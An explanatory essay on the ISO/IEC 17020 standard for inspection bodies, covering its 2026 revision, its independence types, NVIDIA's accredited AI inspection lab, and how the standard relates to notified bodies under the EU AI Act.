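# ISO/IEC 17020 Inspection Bodies as a Model for Inspecting AI Systems

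## What is an inspection body, and what does ISO/IEC 17020 require of it?

An inspection body is an organisation, or a defined part of one, that examines things and determines whether they meet stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for such bodies. It covers inspectors' competence and impartiality and the consistency of their work. It has no technical requirements for the things they inspect, which it calls items, so it can be used in very different fields. UKAS, which assesses inspection bodies in Britain, includes amusement devices, pipelines, biomass cargoes and farmed fish in its *Master terms glossary and change mapping ISO IEC 17020* (2026). A2LA, an American counterpart, has programmes under the same standard for forensic examination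 and cybersecurity.

### A lift inspection, and what it is not

In Britain, for example, the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 (LOLER) require whoever is responsible for a lift at work to have a competent person thoroughly examine it at regular intervals, usually every six months if it carries people. HSE's *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2008), a leaflet from the workplace safety regulator, describes how the examiner checks the doors and their interlocks, the suspension ropes, the brakes and the overload detection, among other things. The examiner decides how detailed the examination should be based on the lift's age, condition and use, and may call for tests. The owner then gets a signed report, normally within 28 days, listing any defect that is or may become dangerous, with a date for its repair.

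Much of this requires judgement, such as deciding how worn a door lock can be before it "may become" a danger. ISO (2026) defines inspection as examining an item and determining whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, through professional judgement, to general ones.

Testing is narrower than inspection. A laboratory tests a rope by pulling a length of it until it snaps, following a set procedure, and reporting the load. The standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. An inspector can use the laboratory's figure but still has to decide whether the rope is acceptable on a particular lift. ISO (2012) wrote in the introduction to the previous edition of ISO/IEC 17020 that inspection overlaps with testing and certification, but that many types of inspection need professional judgement to decide whether something is acceptable against general requirements.

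Certification is a third party's formal attestation that requirements are met. The lift trade has two kinds, and Lift Cert Ltd does both. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the firm covers product certification under ISO/IEC 17065. For this, the firm assesses lifts and their safety components against the essential safety requirements of the lift regulations, for instance by examining a design before the manufacturer sells lifts built to it. A separate UKAS *Schedule of Accreditation* (2024) covers management-system certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1. For this, the firm assesses how a company that makes or installs lifts runs its work, typically against the quality management standard ISO 9001. A management-system certificate covers the company's processes and does not guarantee that every lift the company installs is sound.

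These activities build on one another. According to HSE, a new lift with a current declaration of conformity needs no initial thorough examination, so in-service inspection begins where the manufacturer's conformity procedures end. A certification scheme can also use inspection to monitor products it has already certified. Some inspections only report an item's condition, without a verdict, because that is all the client wants to know.

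### Who checks the inspector

Accreditation is the usual way to check an inspector's claim to be competent. An accreditation body assesses the inspection body against ISO/IEC 17020 and attests that it is competent for a listed range of work. For example, UKAS's one-page *Schedule of Accreditation* (2024) for Industrial Safety Inspections Limited, a firm in Tamworth, covers in-service inspection of lifting equipment, including passenger lifts, under LOLER and two other sets of regulations, from one address. If the firm also inspected boilers, its accreditation would not cover that work.

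National accreditation bodies have an arrangement for recognising one another's accreditations. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has managed it since 1 January 2026. Global ACI took over the work of two older associations, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). It manages the arrangement under which UKAS's accreditations are recognised, UKAS accredits the firm in Tamworth, and the firm inspects the lift.

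UKAS attests that the firm is competent to inspect lifts, but not that any particular lift is safe. Its assessors review the firm's management system and technical work at scheduled visits, without re-examining the lifts. A certificate that UKAS (2026) issued under a sister standard attests technical competence "for a defined scope", subject to continuing conformity with UKAS requirements. HSE likewise calls accreditation "an indication of the competence" of an inspection body. LOLER requires a competent person, who need not be accredited, and the owner remains legally responsible for the lift throughout.

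### Three editions

ISO/IEC 17020 began as EN 45004, a standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote partly to support the conformity assessment modules in European product law. European countries had until September 1995 to adopt it. ISO's conformity assessment committee, CASCO, adopted the text through a fast-track procedure as ISO/IEC 17020:1998, which replaced two older guides. ISO largely kept the European wording, and *General criteria for the operation of various types of bodies performing inspection* (1998) tells readers to take "this European Standard" to mean "this International Standard". CASCO revised the standard in 2012 and again in 2026.

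UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2026) gives the third edition's publication date as 27 March 2026, while European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, gives 31 March. The difference matters little because the three-year transition agreed by ILAC's members runs from 27 March 2026 to 27 March 2029, according to the transition policy of the accreditation body IAS (2026). After that, accreditation to the 2012 edition lapses.

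Since 1 September 2026, UKAS has accepted new applications only for the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020. Bodies already accredited can choose which edition their assessors use until the end of 2027, and from January 2028 every assessment uses the new one. So at the end of 2026, many accredited inspection bodies are presumably still working to the 2012 edition.

The best-known change reduces the categories of independence from three to two. ISO also added clauses on the control of data and on risks and opportunities, and replaced some prescriptive rules with requirements about results. For example, the 2012 edition required internal audits at least once every twelve months, while the new one requires them at planned intervals, covering every requirement, field and site.

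### One inspection, clause by clause

ISO sells the full text of the standard for 155 Swiss francs (ISO, 2026), but accreditation bodies publish free guides to it. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, goes through the clauses one at a time. Suppose the manager of an office block asks an accredited body to examine a passenger lift.

Before taking the job, the body reviews the request (clause 7.1). It must establish which lift to inspect, what type of inspection to do and which requirements to inspect against, and confirm that it has the people, equipment and methods for the work. If the request is inappropriate, it must tell the manager. It can accept special conditions from the client only if they don't compromise its impartiality or the validity of the result.

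The requirements come from outside the standard. Here they come from LOLER. In other cases they might come from a technical standard, a contract or an inspection scheme, which is a set of rules that describes the item, identifies the requirements and provides the method. ISO/IEC 17020 can help inspectors apply requirements competently and consistently, but it does not supply adequate requirements where nobody has written them.

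The body next needs an inspection method (7.2), and it uses a standard one if one exists. Otherwise, competent staff develop a method as a planned piece of work. The body must validate any non-standard method and keep the records. NATA describes the aim of validation as confirming that a modified method gives accurate and repeatable results. The written method must also cover sampling, the criteria for deciding on conformity, and how the inspector will verify information that the client supplies. This verification matters for a lift because the examiner relies partly on the owner's maintenance records. Even standard methods leave room for interpretation, and NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026) requires bodies to record how they interpret any ambiguous method or specification.

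At the site, the inspector identifies the lift uniquely, so that nobody confuses it with another in the same shaft, and checks that it is ready for inspection (7.3). If the lift doesn't match the description in the contract, the body records the mismatch and contacts the client before continuing.

The inspection body must promptly record its observations and any equipment that significantly influences the result (7.4). Anyone who amends a record must keep the original. NATA's long list of what counts as a record includes photographs, calculations and the customer's verbal instructions. Under clause 7.5, which is new, the body must validate the computer systems that handle inspection data, authorise and validate software changes before implementing them, and protect the records from tampering and loss.

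The report (7.6) identifies the body, the lift, the date of inspection and the results. An authorised person approves it, and it must be traceable to the inspector who did the work. It includes a statement of conformity "where applicable", which allows for inspections that describe an item without judging whether it conforms. If the client agrees, the body can send a simplified report, provided the remaining information stays readily available.

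If the manager disputes the verdict, the appeals procedure applies (7.7). The people who decide the appeal, or who review and approve that decision, cannot be those who made the original decision. Complaints have their own procedure (7.8). The body must now publish a description of both procedures, whereas the 2012 edition required it to provide one only on request. The February 2025 draft of the third edition, in CEN's *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* (2026), defines an appeal as a request by the client and a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction from anyone. Under those definitions, a tenant who thinks the lift is unsafe can complain about the inspection but cannot appeal against its result.

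Sometimes the inspection body itself finds a mistake. If a gauge turns out to have been faulty, for example, the body takes it out of service and works out which earlier inspections it affected (6.2.10). The body then decides whether those results can stand and, where necessary, notifies clients and recalls the work (8.5.3).

### What has to be in place beforehand

Much of the standard concerns the inspection body itself, and the largest part of that is competence. Each body works out what its inspectors need to know, then trains, authorises and monitors them (6.1). The standard prescribes no fixed list of skills, as IAS (2026) points out in a newsletter, but it does specify the kind of knowledge inspectors need: how people make and use the product, what defects can occur, and how much a given deviation matters. New inspectors work under a mentor at first. After that, someone competent must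 watch each inspector at work, unless there is enough other evidence that the inspector is still performing well. NATA requires at least one on-site observation every three years.

That is not very often, and inspection mostly lacks the proficiency testing that is common among testing laboratories, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. NATA notes that such testing is not a usual or expected part of accreditation for most types of inspection. So an accreditor will often have little direct evidence on whether two inspectors would reach the same verdict on the same lift, and has to rely on training records and observed visits.

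If a measurement significantly influences the inspection result, the body must be able to trace it to the International System of Units, for example through calibration by a competent laboratory (6.2.7). Measurements from a rope-diameter gauge can easily be traced this way. Where such traceability is technically impossible, clause 6.2.8 allows other references, including certified reference materials and consensus standards that are clearly described and accepted as fit for the purpose, but some accepted reference must still exist.

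Clause 6.2.9 covers technology that inspectors use, and for the first time it names artificial intelligence, alongside augmented reality and remote inspection. The body must ensure that the technology is suitable, protect the integrity and security of the data, and maintain the hardware and software. The rule is old, though its list of examples is now longer; the 1998 edition already required inspection bodies to test their software. NATA adds that the duty applies however novel the technology is, and that the body must reassess the technology whenever a change could affect the outcome. The clause treats AI as an inspector's tool and does not address how to inspect an AI system.

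An inspection body should normally do its own inspecting (6.3). It may use another provider only in exceptional circumstances, such as the draft's examples of a sudden overload of work, key staff falling ill or equipment being temporarily out of action. It must tell the client beforehand and allow them to object, and it remains responsible for the result. The standard as first published omitted the word "only" from this rule, which made it read like an instruction to outsource whenever circumstances were exceptional. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026), includes the June 2026 correction. Under the draft, an outside expert who contracts to work within the body's own management system does not count as a subcontractor, so the rule is less strict than it looks.

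The body also needs insurance or reserves against its liabilities (5.2.4). The 2026 edition requires it to analyse the risks of its inspections, assess what they could cost, set its cover to match, and show its reasoning.

An inspection body must keep whatever it learns or creates during an inspection confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure (4.2). If the law requires disclosure, the body must notify the client unless the law forbids it. For example, LOLER requires a lift examiner who finds an existing or imminent risk of serious personal injury to send a copy of the report to the enforcing authority. Without a law or contract that requires disclosure, ISO/IEC 17020 gives the public no right to see a bad result.

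Clause 4.1 requires the body to keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships, and to demonstrate how it eliminates or minimises each one. The draft's explanatory note lists ownership, governance, management, personnel, shared resources, finances, contracts and marketing as possible sources. The body also must not pay its people in a way that influences inspection results. The 1998 edition was more specific. Inspectors' pay could not depend directly on how many inspections they carried out, and could in no case depend on the results. The present wording is broad enough to cover piece rates that encourage hurried work, but because it doesn't mention them, someone has to argue that it applies.

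The pay rule covers the people who inspect. The owner of the lift may still choose the inspection body and pay its fee, as is normal, and the standard then relies on the general duty not to let commercial or financial pressure compromise impartiality. These rules apply equally to every inspection body. Clause 5.1 refers separately to two sets of requirements in Annex A, which set out how independent a body must be from those who make, own or use the item.

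## How independent must an inspector be?

Every inspection body must be impartial, which means being objective about the result of an inspection. According to the final draft of the 2026 edition, in iTeh Standards' *Conformity assessment*, an objective body either has no conflicts of interest or resolves them so that they don't affect its work. Independence depends on the body's ties, such as who owns it, whom it reports to and what other work it does. An engineer employed by a lift maker may judge the company's lifts fairly, and one with no tie to any lift company may still go easy on a friend.

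The types in the published standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), show how independent an inspection body is, according to its introduction. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020) describes Type A, the strictest type, as increasing confidence in impartiality but removing only some of the risks to it. A Type A body still has to find and deal with the rest.

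### Types A, B and C

The 2012 edition, which is still in use during the transition, has three types.

A Type A body carries out third-party inspections. It is independent of the parties involved and has no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the kind of thing it inspects.

A Type B body is an in-house inspection department. According to International Accreditation Service's training handbook, *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020:2012*, it must be a separate and identifiable part of its parent organisation and may inspect only for that parent. Its inspectors' responsibilities must be clearly separate from those of other staff, and they may not design, make, supply, install, use or maintain the items they inspect. Type B covers both first-party inspection, such as a valve manufacturer's department checking valves before the company sells them, and second-party inspection,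 such as a refinery's department checking valves that the refinery is buying.

Type C covers the remaining bodies with ties to the items they inspect, including those that inspect for outside customers. ILAC recommends it for sectors where most people able to inspect an item also work with it in some other way. A strict independence rule in those sectors would leave hardly anyone to inspect.

Type B is a legitimate status, and European law gives some Type B bodies a role. A user inspectorate is the inspection department of a company that operates pressure equipment, such as boilers and reactor vessels. The EU's Pressure Equipment Directive lets user inspectorates assess equipment for use on their own group's sites, where the company would suffer directly from a bad inspection. European Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) names ISO/IEC 17020 as the preferred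 standard for accrediting them and specifies "Independence Type B".

### Why two types replaced three

European Accreditation published that list in May 2026, two months after ISO abolished Type B. The new edition has only Type A and Type non-A, which covers every body that doesn't meet the Type A requirements.

The reason ISO (2026) gives is that having two types "reduces ambiguity and improves practical application". European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* repeats this word for word. According to NATA's *Update on the Revision of ISO/IEC 17020* (2025), ISO's conformity assessment committee balloted its members in 2022, and the working group that followed reviewed the independence rules and took account of requests for clarification. Presumably part of the difficulty was telling type B from type C, which depends on how separate a department is and whom it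 serves. Neither is always obvious in a large group with many subsidiaries.

The requirements for Type non-A come from the old Type C, as NATA's clause-by-clause comparison shows. There are two:

- The organisation must adequately segregate responsibility and accountability for inspection from its other activities.
- The same person may not both inspect an item and design, make, supply, install, service or maintain it.

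A company can meet both conditions even if its inspectors and designers sit at neighbouring desks. These conditions are looser than those for Type B. Under the 2012 rules, an in-house valve inspector could not design valves at all, because ILAC took "items inspected" to mean the whole category listed on the accreditation certificate. The 2026 rules allow the inspector to design one valve and inspect another.

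The rule that different people must make and inspect an item also has an exception. An inspection scheme may explicitly allow one person to do both, as long as this doesn't compromise the results. ILAC's guidance on the previous edition refers to a "regulatory requirement" and accepts an exception only if it appears in legislation or in a regulator's public guidance. The exception is now wider because an industry can run a scheme without a regulator.

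The label also gives a customer less information. "Type B" meant that a body inspected only for its parent, so it had no outside customers. "Type non-A" could describe a refinery's inspectorate or a manufacturer that sells inspections to its own business partners. ISO seems to have anticipated the problem. The contents page of the February 2025 draft, published by CEN, lists an annex on the rationale for the change and on extra requirements to consider for former Type B and Type C bodies. Neither the final draft that November nor the published edition includes the annex.

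A scheme can still include the old distinction, because clause 5.1 requires an inspection body to meet any independence requirements its scheme imposes. European Accreditation will probably have to do something similar for user inspectorates before accreditations to the 2012 edition lapse in 2029.

### The tests for Type A

Clause A.1 of Annex A sets the requirements for Type A, and NATA reproduces them almost in full. Suppose a firm that inspects lifts wants to qualify.

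The firm must be independent of the parties involved, including the lift's manufacturer and installer. NATA explains that the 2026 edition also counts purchasers and regulators as parties, but not the general public.

**Conflicting activities.** Neither the firm nor its staff may do anything that could conflict with their independence of judgement. Annex A names eight such activities: the design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use and maintenance of the items. A firm that services lifts therefore can't be Type A for lifts, even if it inspects only lifts it has never serviced. ILAC adds consultancy on any of these activities. Under notes in the 2012 edition, which International Accreditation Service reproduces, the firm's inspectors may still ride the lift to their own office, explain their findings to a client or clarify a requirement.

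The 2026 edition extends the ban to similar competitive items, so a company that makes one brand of lift can't be a Type A inspector of another brand. ILAC had already reached much the same result by reading "items inspected" as a category. It aimed to keep the market and the inspector from influencing each other.

**The same legal entity.** The firm can't be part of a company that does any of the eight things, however separate its department is.

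The independence tests also cover common ownership. If one owner holds both the inspection firm and a lift maker, the firm passes only if the owner cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. International Accreditation Service gives the example of a holding company whose subsidiaries are separate legal entities, where neither the parent nor the sister companies can affect a result.

**Shared board appointees.** The same owner may have appointed people to both boards. That is acceptable only if their functions have no influence on inspection outcomes. For example, a bank that has lent a company money might insist on a board seat to watch how the company is run, without taking part in decisions.

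**Shared management.** The firm and the lift maker must not report directly to the same higher level of management unless this cannot influence the outcome of the inspection. They may share a superior for matters unrelated to the lifts, such as payroll.

The last test covers any other way a separate company could influence an inspection, including contracts that give that company control or authority over the inspection body. The 2012 wording covered contractual commitments "that may have an ability to influence" the outcome.

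Several of these tests depend on what counts as influence. Under the handbook's definition, taken from an earlier version of ILAC's guidance, people can influence an outcome if they can affect which inspector gets a job, what the verdict is, what an individual inspector earns or what a particular assignment pays, or if they can change how a particular assignment is carried out. For example, an owner who decides which inspector visits which customer has influence, even if the owner never mentions a verdict.

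### Met or not met

Inspection bodies deal with most threats to impartiality by reducing them. If an inspector's brother works for the client, for example, the body sends someone else. ILAC doesn't allow this approach for the tests on conflicting activities and on belonging to the same legal entity. It calls these tests binary, meaning that a body can't partly meet them or make up for failing them with a risk analysis and control measures. The only remedy is to end the situation, by selling the maintenance business or leaving the parent company.

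Internal controls cannot satisfy the two tests of what an organisation does and what it belongs to. Good controls do not change the fact that a lift maker makes lifts. The tests on ownership, boards and management each have an exception for links to other companies that carry no influence, and ILAC accepts controls as a way to qualify for it. A holding company could, for example, give up any say over inspectors' pay and assignments. The result is still yes or no, although ILAC concedes that reaching it can be complex.

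An inspection body's type applies to a particular activity. The same firm could be Type A for inspecting lifts and Type C for inspecting the boilers it also repairs, but it can't offer both types for the same activity.

### NVIDIA's inspection lab

The best-known accreditation of an AI inspection body under this standard is NVIDIA Corporation's. NVIDIA sells AI hardware and software, including chips and software that run many self-driving systems. The American accreditation body ANAB accredited it to the 2012 edition on 2 January 2025. The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) lists NVIDIA as a "Type C (second party) body".

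The lab, now called the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, inspects products that other companies build on NVIDIA's platforms. NVIDIA announced it as a service for automotive partners, with the car-parts maker Continental and a Sony sensor business as the first participants. Riccardo Mariani, NVIDIA's head of industry safety and the contact person on the certificate, said the lab could verify "the correctness of the integration" of partners' products with NVIDIA's safety and cybersecurity requirements.

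The original scope was automotive. It covered these subjects:

- functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions (ISO 26262)
- hazards that arise even when a system works as designed (ISO 21448)
- cybersecurity (ISO/SAE 21434)
- the use of AI in safety-related functions (ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469)
- six United Nations vehicle regulations.

In June 2025 ANAB widened the scope to include industrial, robotic and agricultural systems, adding IEC 61508, ISO 13849, ISO 25119 and ISO 18497. ANAB (2025) named humanoid robots, autonomous forklifts and autonomous surgery among the possible applications. The Type C label remained in the second version of the scope, which is dated 6 June and attached to ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025).

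That scope has eleven entries. In nine of them, the lab checks products against NVIDIA's own requirements, such as its safety manuals, which are based on the published standards. In all eleven, the lab inspects by reviewing documents. NVIDIA said at the launch that it expected to add testing, but the June 2025 scope contains none.

None of this breaks the standard's rules, which allow inspection against in-house requirements, and NVIDIA probably knows better than anyone how a partner can misuse its chips. But the lab could not be Type A, because it is part of the legal entity that designs and sells the platform inside the inspected product. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in partners' products reaching the market. A favourable result means that NVIDIA has read the documents and considers that a partner has met the requirements, most of which NVIDIA wrote.

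The publicity makes the lab sound more independent than it is. When ANAB widened the scope, Mariani called the lab's work "rigorous, independent evaluation". A year later, on 22 June 2026, ANAB (2026) announced the lab as its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI systems, under a headline about "independent assurance". ANAB doesn't mention Type C in the announcement. Part of the announcement is accurate, because ANAB is independent of NVIDIA and says that its accreditation independently verifies how the lab operates. But this doesn't make the lab's verdicts on robots independent, though a reader could easily think that it does. NVIDIA was clearer in its launch post, where it said that the lab complements "independent third-party certification bodies" such as TÜV SÜD.

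The certificate expires on 2 January 2027. ANAB publishes the current scope online and can revise it at any time, so the June 2025 version may not be the last. If ANAB renews the accreditation under the 2026 edition and the lab is still part of NVIDIA, the label will have to be Type non-A, and the words "second party", which gave some indication of NVIDIA's interest, may disappear.

### Four AI inspectors

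The tests give fairly clear answers for some possible inspectors of AI systems and awkward ones for others. The following four are invented.

A developer's red team, which attacks its employer's models to find their weaknesses, can't be Type A, however freely it may criticise, because it belongs to the company that designs them. It could be Type non-A if the company segregates its responsibilities and nobody on the team inspects a model that they helped to build. The second condition can be hard to meet because red-teamers often help to fix what they find. Someone who writes training data to stop a model from giving dangerous answers has arguably helped to design it. The old Type B would have kept such people out of inspection altogether. The 2026 rules would still let them inspect a different model, but this leaves open whether the next version of the same model is a different item.

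Suppose one AI company inspects a rival's model. The two share no owner, directors or managers, so the inspecting company passes the tests on links between companies. It still fails to qualify as Type A because it makes similar competitive items. It might be harsh to hurt a competitor, or lenient because it expects the same treatment when its own model is inspected. Both it and the developer's own red team could be Type non-A, so the label would not distinguish them, even though their biases might be opposite.

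Whether an outside evaluator that also sells consultancy can be Type A depends on what the consultancy covers. The evaluator may report that a model reveals private data under a certain kind of attack and explain how it found this out. If it then charges the developer for advice on retraining the model, it is consulting on design and, on ILAC's reading, loses Type A status. Advising a different developer would have the same effect, since the ban covers the whole category of items. To avoid this, the evaluator could stop consulting or move the consultancy into a separate company under the same owner. If it moved the consultancy, it would have to pass the ownership and management tests, which it could do by showing that neither the owner nor the sister company influences inspections. Advice on something unrelated, such as office leases, is not on the list of conflicting activities, but the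 evaluator would still have to manage the threat that the income posed to its impartiality.

**A government institute** may not easily qualify as independent under the 2026 wording, even though it sells nothing and competes with nobody. If regulators count as parties involved, an institute that is part of the regulator or answers to it is hard to call independent of the parties. The same applies if it belongs to a ministry buying the model. Unlike the tests on ownership and management, the test on parties has no exception for ties without influence.

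The final draft, in iTeh Standards' copy, treats a governmental inspection body as a legal entity because of its governmental status. If that entity is the whole state, the inspector is part of the same entity that buys and uses AI, and that may build it in a defence laboratory. The 2012 notes exempt items that another part of the same entity needs for its operations, which would cover civil servants using a chatbot but doesn't cover building a competing model.

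An institute that is a separate legal entity and does not report to the regulator or the purchaser would have a much better case for Type A. Without that separation, it could be classed as Type non-A, like the red team and the rival. A law could still appoint it as an inspector, since ISO/IEC 17020 only determines which type it may claim. Laws can also set their own independence rules, as the EU AI Act does for notified bodies.

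### When the client pays

An inspection body can qualify as Type A even if the company under inspection pays it. None of the tests in A.1 mentions fees. The test on contracts covers commitments that let another company influence the outcome, for example by giving it authority over the inspection body. An ordinary agreement to inspect something for a price gives no such power. A contract that paid the body only if the product passed would be different, because it would give the body a financial reason to pass the product.

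The standard covers fees only under its general impartiality clauses. A note in the final draft adds commissions for referring new clients to the relationships that an inspection body must watch, but says such relationships do not necessarily threaten impartiality. The International Accreditation Service explicitly lists overdependence on a client's fees and fear of losing the client as sources of bias.

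In practice, the body writes an analysis of its risks. ILAC offers a blank table with columns for the situation, the risk, the control measure and where the measure belongs in the management system. Managers review the analysis, and the accreditation body's assessors check it. If one client provides much of the income, the body might have a second inspector review each verdict from that client's inspections, or give sales staff no say in who does them. ILAC warns that a body may have policies and procedures without having the integrity they describe.

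The impartiality clauses don't limit the share of income a body may earn from one client, or require clients to change inspectors after a number of years. A firm that inspects lifts for a thousand owners can afford to lose one over a failed inspection, but a Type A body could get all its income from three AI developers and risk losing a third or more of it each time it failed one.

A purchaser or a regulator could commission and pay for the inspection, which would end the developer's hold over the fee. The standard defines the client as whoever requests the inspection, and the final draft notes that this need not be whoever provides the item. But the 2026 edition counts both purchasers and regulators as parties involved, with their own interests in the result, so the inspection body would still have to manage pressure from whoever pays it.

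## Do notified bodies under the EU AI Act work as inspection bodies?

Notified bodies under the EU AI Act mostly do not work as inspection bodies. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment under a product law, and it usually shows its competence through accreditation. European Accreditation prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard, for the AI Act's own third-party procedure, set out in Annex VII. A notified body following Annex VII does a good deal of work that would count as inspection, but its accreditor assesses it as a certification body. ISO/IEC 17020 is used less, mainly through older product laws that the AI Act relies on.

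### When the Act requires a notified body

The Act requires conformity assessment only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and Article 43 determines who does it. A guide for developers from Spain's AI supervision agency reproduces the original article (AESIA, 2025). For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) checks its own compliance without a notified body.

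Biometric systems are the exception. They include remote identification, emotion recognition and systems that sort people into categories. Their providers can choose between self-assessment and outside assessment under Annex VII if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU recognises as matching a law's requirements. Otherwise they must use Annex VII. The European Commission expected the first harmonised standards for the Act to come out in 2026, but it must review them before they have this legal effect. If neither the standards nor the Commission's substitute specifications are ready when the rules start to apply, every provider of a biometric system will need outside assessment.

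A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if the biometric system will be used by the police, by immigration or asylum authorities, or by an EU institution. Such an authority could hardly be a Type A inspection body, because the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 counts regulators among the parties involved.

The Commission can also extend Annex VII to the other uses in Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

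A different procedure applies to AI systems in products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system that serves as a safety component in one of these products is high-risk only if the law governing that product requires third-party assessment. The provider then follows the procedure in that law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements.

### What the notified body examines

Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the AI system's technical documentation. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, quotes the provisions on access. The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as its task requires. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the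 provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself.

Access to the model is harder to get. A notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity and made a reasoned request. This access is subject to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property.

If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A provider that gets its certificate still faces surveillance of its quality management system, which can include more tests of the AI system.

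Much of a notified body's assessment fits ISO's definition of inspection, including the use of professional judgement. NVIDIA's lab reviews documents in a broadly similar way under ISO/IEC 17020. Annex VII of the AI Act adds a certificate, an audit of the company and continuing surveillance.

### Article 31 compared with Type A

Article 31 of the Act sets the requirements for notified bodies, and its independence rules resemble those for Type A inspection bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top management and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything else that could conflict with their independence of judgement, in particular consultancy. The body may still use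 an assessed system that it needs for its own operations.

The Act is stricter than Type A about which products an inspector may not develop. A Type A inspector of emotion-recognition software could presumably develop a tool for marking exams, since the two products don't compete. Article 31 would rule this out if the exam tool were high-risk.

Article 31 is looser than ISO/IEC 17020 about people and ownership. The Type A ban on conflicting activities covers all the body's staff, whereas Article 31 names top management and assessors and prohibits direct involvement. Article 31 also has no separate tests for common owners, shared directors and contracts. If an AI developer owned a stake in a notified body, the national authority would have to judge this under the general duty of independence.

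Under Article 32, authorities presume that a body complies with Article 31 if it demonstrates that it meets the relevant harmonised standard, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. The authority still has to satisfy itself that the body meets the rest. For example, Article 31 requires staff with experience of the relevant types of AI systems and data, while ISO/IEC 17065 can only require competence in general terms because it also covers products such as boilers and toys.

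### The dispute over certification and inspection

Countries were accrediting notified bodies for the same work against different standards, so European Accreditation set out to choose one preferred standard for each procedure. Its members disagreed, notably over ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17020.

Supporters of 17020 could point to existing practice. European Accreditation acknowledges that many notified bodies for electromagnetic compatibility were already accredited to 17020, and that this was not uncommon for lifts. Some members also objected that 17065 does not mention professional judgement, which assessors often need, especially when they verify a single product against the law.

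The project team agreed that 17020 suited some cases, but it wanted a single standard for each procedure, and its reviewers mostly chose 17065. It rejected 17020 outright for type examination, in which a notified body examines a design or specimen before production. The examination includes a design review, which the team considers a certification function. The team replied that 17065's general competence clause covers professional judgement.

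That reply is rather weak for AI. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and someone has to decide what is appropriate for a particular system. ISO/IEC 17020 covers in much more detail how to train and monitor the people who make such decisions.

The form of the result is a stronger argument for 17065. For one-off boats, the experts considered both standards and chose 17065 partly because the procedure ends in a certificate, as Annex VII does. European Accreditation justifies using 17065 for Annex VII by saying that the procedure goes beyond a quality-system audit and includes technical documentation, "which falls under product certification". This explains why it didn't choose ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifying management systems, but not why an inspection body couldn't examine the documentation. The better objection to 17020 is probably that Annex VII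 also requires an audit of the quality management system, which inspection bodies are not accredited to do.

The EU directive on transportable pressure equipment, such as gas cylinders, specifically requires ISO/IEC 17020, and the drafters of the AI Act could have done the same.

### Where ISO/IEC 17020 still applies

ISO/IEC 17020 applies to notified bodies in three ways. Most directly, it is the preferred standard for some procedures in product laws. These laws mostly take their procedures from a common EU set of modules, lettered A to H. In Module A the manufacturer checks its own product, in Module B a notified body examines the type, and in Module H a notified body audits the manufacturer's whole quality system. Numbered variants such as A1 add or change steps.

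The standards that European Accreditation prefers for some of these procedures are as follows.

| Procedure | Notified body's main task | Preferred standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex VII | Audit the quality system and examine technical documentation | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Module B | Examine a design or specimen | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Module G | Verify each product | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Module H | Audit the full quality system | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus product knowledge |
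| Lifts, final inspection | Inspect the finished lift | ISO/IEC 17020, Type A |
| Pressure equipment, Module A2 | Check products at random intervals | ISO/IEC 17020, Type A |
| Recreational craft, Modules A1 and C1 | Supervise tests of specific aspects | ISO/IEC 17020 |

ISO/IEC 17020 also applies to certification bodies, because ISO/IEC 17065 requires any inspection they carry out to meet the relevant requirements of 17020. This is probably the most important way that 17020 applies to AI, because it covers Annex VII. An accreditor could use these requirements to ask how a notified body validates its methods for examining an AI system, or how it knows that two assessors would reach the same verdict. The body would still be accredited for certification and would have no independence type.

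The remaining route is through Module H. An auditor accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1 may know little about the product despite knowing management systems well, so European Accreditation adds competence requirements from 17020. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) lists seven provisions of clause 6.1, which in the 2012 edition cover inspectors' product knowledge, training and monitoring. They are meant to enable auditors to make professional judgements about the product's requirements.

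### How much AI would inspection bodies assess?

Jacobs and his three co-authors work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own names. To find out which procedures the AI Act leads to when it refers to other laws, they built a table of procedures and product categories. For each category, they marked which procedures a manufacturer may choose, alone or in combination. They then looked up the preferred standard for each procedure in European Accreditation's list.

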